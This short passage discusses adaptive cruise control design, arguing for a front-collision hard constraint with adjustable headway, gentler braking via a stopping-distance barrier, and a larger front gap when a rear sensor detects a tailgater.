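The best compromise for ACC is probably to make avoiding a front collision the hard constraint and keep the comfortable headway adjustable. In an emergency, a rule that requires a 1.8 s headway reserves space in front of the car that a vehicle behind may need. A stopping-distance barrier lets the car brake more gently whenever there is room, and a rear sensor can detect when that would help. When the car detects a tailgater, it can also lengthen its front gap in advance, which protects both vehicles and does not require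 predicting exactly when the other driver will brake.
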